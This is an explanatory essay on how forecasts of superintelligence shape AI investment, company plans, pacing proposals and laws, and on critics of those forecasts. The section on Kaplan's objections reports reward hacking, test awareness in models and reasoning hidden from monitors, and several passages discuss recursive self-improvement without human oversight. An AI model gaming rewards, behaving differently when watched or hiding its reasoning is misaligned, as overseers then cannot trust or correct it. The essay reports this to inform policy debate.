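SoftBank's founder cites superintelligence as the reason for investing in OpenAI, but the investment could pay off without it. The funding round that SoftBank led in March 2025 valued OpenAI at $300 billion, about 15 times the annualized revenue it had reached by December. That is expensive, but investors have paid similar multiples for other fast-growing software companies. SoftBank makes money if OpenAI's profits eventually justify the price, or if other investors pay more for the shares before then.

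### Lenders to data centres

Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* cites the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages about $1.3 trillion a year, or 3.6% of US GDP, a larger share of the economy than the railway or telecoms booms took. According to Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026), companies increasingly pay for it with forms of debt that hide the real risk.

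Lenders need a singularity less than other investors do. A bank that lends at 7% earns 7% whether its borrower's revenue doubles or grows a thousandfold, but it can lose most of the loan if demand for computing falls short of expectations.

An intelligence explosion could even hurt lenders. If the interest-rate test is right, real rates would rise, which would reduce the value of existing fixed-rate loans. A ten-year loan at 7% loses about a quarter of its value when market rates rise to 11%. Better chips could also make the chips used as collateral obsolete. Lenders do best if demand grows steadily enough for borrowers to repay them.

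The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip company invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips, so trouble at one quickly reaches the other. The Bank also thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI producing the profits investors expected.

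Losses had already spread in July. The trading firm Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion that month, its first monthly loss in about a decade, as Aschenbrenner's fund ran into trouble and share prices fell, according to Fortune (2026).

Furman's simulation, which uses the Federal Reserve's model, suggests that a wider crash would do modest damage. If the data-centre boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is far from a recession. But Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to understate the effects of shocks and has important limitations in dealing with the financial system, where the Bank of England sees the danger.

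## How do AI companies and lawmakers use these forecasts?

AI companies use forecasts of superintelligence to decide how much to build and what research to pursue. If a forecast changes, investors can sell, but a company still has the data centres it has already built. Since autumn 2026, AI companies have also used these forecasts to argue for slowing down, and members of the US Congress have drafted limits of their own.

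### Building capacity early

On an earnings call in October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that people disagreed about when superintelligence would arrive, so Meta would build computing capacity early to be ready for the most optimistic case. If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the chips in its core business, which he said could profitably use far more computing than it had. In the worst case, he said, Meta would build new infrastructure more slowly until it needed all the capacity it already owned.

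This plan can make sense even if early superintelligence is unlikely. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on early capacity. If superintelligence comes soon, the company profits by $400 billion. If not, it still gets $80 billion of use from the chips and loses $20 billion. Building early then pays off on average if the chance of early superintelligence is above 20/420, or about 5%. If the chips had no other use, the chance would have to be above 20%.

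According to Fortune, Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, Microsoft about $170 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Amazon about $220 billion. The combined total is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. At this scale, the fallback is less comfortable than Zuckerberg made it sound. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Meta's free cash flow below zero. Chips also get cheaper for the same performance. If performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, a company that buys chips two and a half years before it needs them pays twice as much as it would have by waiting.

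Companies without a fallback have to be more careful. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked whether the company was buying too little computing power for its own timelines. He replied that a company that bought enough for the fastest growth could go bankrupt if that growth came a year late. He expected powerful AI within a few years, so Anthropic's smaller purchases don't mean its forecast was later than Meta's.

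### OpenAI's dated targets

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said the company might totally fail. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said then that its models could handle tasks of about five hours and that he expected this length to increase quickly. The targets therefore relied on much the same trend that METR measures with its time horizons.

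OpenAI announced the intern on schedule. The system met the company's own definition because it carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still often had to step in on longer tasks, but an intern needs supervision too, so the claim is reasonable. However, OpenAI chose the target, defined it and judged the result, and no outsider had agreed on a test beforehand.

A target also differs from a forecast because the company can work towards it. If OpenAI fell behind, it could assign more staff and chips or settle for a weaker system. Meeting the 2026 date is therefore some evidence that OpenAI understands its own research, but weaker evidence that the trend will hold until 2028. The second target is harder because an automated researcher would have to choose good questions, the task AI systems have done worst at. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*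 that Pachocki now thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

### Anthropic delays a training run

Amodei's argument for slowing down also starts from a trend. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He wrote that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he was calling for slower improvement in capabilities, partly because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

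On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the run moved from November to January and that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), no incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if security and safety work hasn't progressed enough by January.

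Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a full stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. A government agency could extend the wait. He wants the delay to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds the next without human intervention or understanding.

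### Why does a six-week delay gain only two or three days?

The AI Futures Project ran these measures through its forecasting model. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. The run that starts in January can use six more weeks of improvements in training methods than one started in November, so it should produce a better model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call such unused improvements an overhang. The overhang lets a company catch up quickly once it resumes training, possibly to near where it would have been without the delay.

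If Anthropic delays training a new model by six weeks, it can't recover the help the model would have given its researchers in that time. As a rough illustration, if the model would have made research 6% faster, Anthropic would lose about 2.5 days of progress (0.06 × 42 days). The delay may still be worthwhile because it gives the company six full weeks to improve security and alignment before it trains the model.

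A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the rapid acceleration the group expects, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians with wide ranges, and are based on a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

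Under the feedback equation, the length of the wait would matter a great deal later in an intelligence explosion. Li and colleagues found that a fixed delay prevents growth from becoming infinite at a finite date but still allows it to be extremely fast. With r = 1.39, the total number of doublings would eventually grow nearly fourfold a year with a 90-day wait, about sevenfold with a 60-day wait, and more than 5,000-fold with a 14-day wait. A two-week wait alone would hardly restrain an explosion, although training time would slow progress further.

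Lifland thinks even the longer waits are far too short. The AI Futures Project believes making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the project favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown.

### What should a speed limit measure?

In November, Pachocki proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the loss is

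L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

and the perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Loss doesn't level off as quickly as most benchmark scores do, and a change in it can be an early sign of abilities that nobody has tested yet. Researchers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that can introduce new risks.

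Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, describes these drawbacks in detail.

Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. The table compares OpenAI models by their loss and their score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

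| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, while capability scores did not speed up nearly as much. Researchers disagree about the reason for this difference.

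Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, because customers don't pay for low loss. For example, it could change how it ends pretraining, or train the model partly for some goal other than predicting the next token. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to make a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors would be more likely to notice a lie.

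The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, its small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2, its most capable public model, scored 2.67. Kaplan called this preliminary evidence, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Stronger pretraining is also risky, because models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

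Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how involved people still are. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check models before release. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also suggested reporting how the company divides its computing power among uses.

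### Why compute is a poor proxy

Existing laws use a simpler measure, the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their main safety duties to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan says this is because better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than bigger training runs have. He thinks a developer could possibly stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

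The size of one training run no longer shows how capable the model is. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, though, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

The level of performance that a fixed compute threshold covers depends on how fast compute requirements fall, even if lawmakers didn't intend that. If the compute needed for a given performance falls sixfold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Anthropic has been asking lawmakers since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. At that rate of progress, the change would offset about 15 months, and lawmakers would then have to lower the threshold again.

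International agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters could have the same problem. backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that unmonitored clusters may already be enough to train dangerous models, or may soon be. Another forum user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its 2026 models, so the largest could have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

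### What does a legal limit need that a forecast does not?

The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, the bill had one Republican backer in early December, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the growth limits were among those measures, the limits would start in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before then.

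A legal limit on the growth of AI capability would need a scale with equal steps, which may not exist, while a cap at a fixed level would need only a reliable ranking. The law would also have to specify which models count. Suppose it allowed 30 points a year on Anthropic's index. Anthropic's best public model scored 174.6 in August and 179.4 in November, a pace of about 19 points a year. Its internal models went from 175.8 to 186.3 over the same months, a pace of 42. A regulator who looked only at public models would find Anthropic within the limit, but one who saw the internal models would find it over. The regulator would also have to decide whether three months of data were enough to prove a violation, whereas a forecaster could wait for more.

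A limit also gives companies a reason to distort the measurement. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z, because it would give the correct token a probability of zero. Auditors would easily spot this trick but might miss subtler ones. Some changes to training could also be impossible to classify clearly as cheating or legitimate research, so someone would need the authority to decide.

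In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider a limit on the computing power that companies use to improve AI. They want a definition that slows progress even if companies relabel their work, and that experts can apply consistently. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both conditions but would also restrict safety research. They therefore propose a narrower definition that exempts some work, though in doubtful cases they would rather count too much than too little.

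Regulators would also need access to evidence that companies keep private. METR could still publish its conclusions about Anthropic despite the company's redactions, but a regulator that ordered a company to stop training would probably have to show evidence to a court, and the company would have a strong reason to dispute it.

### Do the companies profit from these forecasts?

Anthropic had an interest in being seen as both close to powerful AI and careful with it. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and that its shares began trading eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. A forecast of imminent superintelligence can attract investors and staff, and strict rules can burden smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused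 Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence, which leads others to race too. He thinks the company sometimes, but not always, accepts a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing. The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay slows Anthropic's progress very little, so the delay is weak evidence that the company would accept a large sacrifice.

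Other statements are harder to explain as marketing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Pachocki conceded that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same about disclosing Anthropic's training compute, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He also thought the lower threshold Anthropic wants could affect it more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. Amodei opposes letting companies escape liability merely by complying with AI laws, a position that would leave Anthropic open to lawsuits even if it followed every rule he proposes.

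## How do critics of such forecasts think decisions should be made?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much to slow down, but both start from the forecast that AI may soon do its own research. Some critics think this forecast is wrong or poorly supported. Others think debating it distracts people from choices they have to make now.

### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them are separate steps, and each has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station,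 because it saved factory owners little until they redesigned their factories.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions in testing could partly reflect the doctor's diagnosis. Self-driving cars improved through a feedback loop similar to that of programs that learn chess by playing themselves, but took more than two decades rather than hours.

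Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful idea. They focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, and AI tools give people more of it too. They therefore expect few areas where AI far outperforms people using AI. For example, they predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is hard to test. An AI that beat professional fundraisers wouldn't refute it, since people often give to charity willingly.

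Critics of such forecasts would not base policy on the probability of a catastrophe. Insurers have records of past car accidents and poker players can calculate odds, but nobody has comparable records or models for AI, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of AI catastrophically acting against its makers' intentions to that of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further observations settled whether it would.

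Critics of such forecasts want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI by funding research and collecting reports of failures. Meanwhile, governments should make society more resilient, for instance by protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. The critics call these "no regret" policies because they would help whatever AI becomes. They mostly oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because many products would then depend on the same model and share its flaws, and fewer outside researchers could study it.

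The asteroid comparison makes waiting look safer than it may be. Astronomers had seven years and only needed to keep watching, but an intelligence explosion might be far along before outside observers could confirm it.

### Could AI research speed up while the economy doesn't?

An AI company can avoid most of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe when it uses its own models for research. It doesn't need a regulator's permission to let an agent write training code, its staff already understand the technology, and a failed experiment usually harms nobody. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that, within a year or two, each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, mostly AI. The essay adds that AI could then improve dramatically while most of the public and policymakers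 barely noticed. Commentators might take the lack of visible change as proof that the companies had exaggerated.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their argument holds no matter how fast AI methods improve, because the benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. This reply is convincing about jobs and economic growth but less convincing about safety, because a company that gives agents access to its own computers has already deployed them.

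Narayanan earlier told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to the usual slow pattern. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, Narayanan (2026) now says the framework is correct "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still isn't very worried about it, and argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

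In September Narayanan responded to an Anthropic chart of how much of its work AI does. He argued that automating tasks doesn't necessarily speed up progress, and that faster progress doesn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. People would still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He wants people to keep doing this work because it lets them stay in control. A closed loop, in which AI improves itself without them, could end that control, and he thinks regulating such a loop is more practical than regulating superintelligence or training compute. Amodei also wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, although he expects powerful AI much sooner than Narayanan does.

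Progress in 2026 has made some of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 out of date. They wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, but by September Narayanan acknowledged that AI wrote nearly all the code at many companies. He added that these companies still needed engineers and were releasing software only moderately faster. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast suggests that automation can speed up progress more than he expected. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about the wider economy has held up better, since AI's effect on national productivity is still small.

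### Does anything support such fast growth?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the singularity is an extraordinary claim without the evidence it needs. He takes the claim to be that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. For that to happen, the AI would have to keep improving itself quickly over many rounds, and Thorstad finds that the leading philosophical arguments don't show that it would.

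He gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find. Economists estimate, for example, that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. One slow step can hold up a whole process, and physics limits how far hardware can improve. According to Harris's *Summary* of the article, hardware has also grown much faster than the performance it produces.

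That last comparison depends on the scale, as it did for chess programs. An explosion also remains possible if ideas get harder to find. The feedback equation already accounts for this, and growth still accelerates if the returns to research effort are large enough.

Researchers have published more evidence about those returns since Thorstad wrote, so the growth assumption is harder to call unsupported. But two of the three ranges that Chan and colleagues cite for the returns ratio include values below 1, and nobody has observed research done entirely by AI. The assumption that such growth would continue for many rounds is still poorly supported.

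*Rebooting the singularity* replies that a weaker version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. This seems right, because AI wouldn't have to be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people to be dangerous. A system only slightly better than the best human hackers could do great damage if someone ran a million copies.

David Thorstad argues for putting money and attention into problems people face now, such as poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism, rather than into the singularity. He makes this argument in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025.

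### Does talking about the singularity do harm?

In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) argued that extrapolation was diverting public debate from moral questions that technology already raised. One example was the "lab on a chip", which takes many measurements from one drop of blood. People assumed that a new Moore's law would transform diagnosis, and began to worry about doctors telling patients they had diseases that could not be cured. But doctors already had more data than they could use, and more measurements would be little help without big advances in biology.

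Nordmann, a philosopher of science, also explained why such claims go unchallenged. When an engineer works with a physiologist, each has to trust what the other says about their own field. Both want the project to succeed, so they may accept claims they would question within their own discipline.

Nordmann's case rested partly on the premise that technology was no longer changing life as quickly as before. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the growth of computing. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) claims that a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If confirmed, such a proof would weaken Nordmann's premise.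 But AI has not yet changed daily life as much as electricity and antibiotics did, so his comparison may still hold.

A reader of the article pointed out that the singularity depends on whether people can build AI that improves itself, and doesn't require a long history of acceleration. Nordmann hardly discussed whether people can build such AI.

Another of Nordmann's examples is the speed of signals from the brain to a computer, which rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts expected it to match the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that sending each bit took great concentration. In 2023 two research teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The enthusiasts were wrong about the date, but the assumption that the method would stay so laborious was also wrong.

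Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, similarly objects that today's language about AI misdirects public concern. Sinha thinks fears about safety "completely hijacked" the debate in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But Sinha also attributes this to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That incident had already happened, so at least part of the debate was about a present problem.

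Nordmann's point about trust may now be the most useful. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, observes that Anthropic commissioned METR's estimate and redacted the most useful evidence shortly before selling shares to the public. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, raises much the same concerns but concludes that a crude form of self-improvement has begun.

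### Does rejecting the date settle what to do?

People who reject a forecast date still have to decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues argue that waiting for experts to agree isn't workable, because they may go on disagreeing until events show who was right. Waiting can also be a bad decision if precautions take years to prepare. Williams, who is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, thinks sceptics must accept that they could be wrong. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

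According to Import AI (2026), the legal scholar Matthew Tokson argues that people have a very poor record of predicting how technologies develop. His argument is a reason to treat critics' predictions that AI will spread slowly with the same caution as predictions that it will advance explosively.

Fortunately, people can sometimes agree on a precaution without agreeing on the forecast. Suppose it costs 1 and fully prevents a loss of 50. If p is the probability of the loss, the precaution is worth taking when 50p is greater than 1, so p must be above 2%. Someone who gives the loss a 10% chance and someone who gives it 60% should both pay. If the precaution costs 20, the threshold rises to 40% and they disagree. Other changes can also drive them apart:

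| Precaution against a loss of 50 | Worth taking if p is above | At 10% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 and works fully | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Costs 20 and works fully | 40% | No | Yes |
| Costs 1, but prevents only a tenth of the loss | 20% | No | Yes |
| Costs 1, but the money would do 8 units of good elsewhere | 16% | No | Yes |
| Costs 1, and does 10 units of harm if the danger isn't real | 18% | No | Yes |

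Thorstad's preference for fighting poverty and disease makes most sense in the fourth case. Even a cheap precaution can be a poor choice if the same money would do more good elsewhere. The last case is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about restrictions. Sarma and colleagues add that such harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count inventions that people never pursued.

The calculation is less useful if nobody can estimate the loss. If the loss could be anything from 5 to 5,000, the threshold probability for a precaution costing 1 is between 20% and 0.02%. It may be easier to ask how large the loss would have to be to justify the precaution. At a probability of 10%, it would have to be more than 10. But if someone treats human extinction as an infinite loss, any precaution that makes it less likely is worth any finite cost, and the calculation can't be used to choose between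 precautions.

People sometimes disagree about whether a precaution helps at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI to a few companies would make catastrophes more likely in the long run. Many people who fear superintelligence think the same about releasing powerful models for anyone to download. If a measure increases the danger it is meant to prevent, a higher probability of that danger is a stronger reason to reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to limiting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, a harm that is hard to quantify.

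### How can people decide without a trusted date?

Scenario planners ask what they would do if a particular future arrived, without first agreeing on how likely it is. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell considered a sudden cut in supply, which helped the company respond when one came in 1973. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for the early arrival of human-level AI as militaries plan for contingencies, because it is plausible and serious and few have prepared for it. However, a scenario doesn't show how much to spend on preparing for it. A detailed story can also seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely.

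Another approach is to choose measures that do reasonably well in many futures. Google, for example, added language models to its tools for finding security flaws in open-source software. Fixing those flaws helps against human criminals today and would also help against a dangerous AI. But measures useful in every future may be too weak for the worst one. Sarma and colleagues concede that, on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time.

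People can also commit in advance to act when they observe certain signs, as OpenAI does in its safety framework. In the April 2025 version, a model was rated "High" for self-improvement if it helped as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and that rating required stronger security. OpenAI gave its first such rating in November 2026, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). The company can act on such a rating without knowing when superintelligence will arrive, but it wrote the threshold, judges whether a model has reached it and can revise the rules.

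Sarma and colleagues also suggest public signs, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against letting these signs trigger decisions automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically in response. People also disagree about whether AI has reached a given threshold. On METR's latest tasks, AI's 50% time horizon is about a working week. If it doubled to two weeks, some would count that as completing projects of several weeks, while others would object that half the attempts still failed.

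A sign is useful only if somebody can see it and has the power to act on it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that California's new proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies. They also note that some people in AI safety expect disaster so soon that they have given up on policy, a response the three writers consider premature. California's legislators could adopt both measures without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive, but they would still have to decide what evidence justifies a shutdown.
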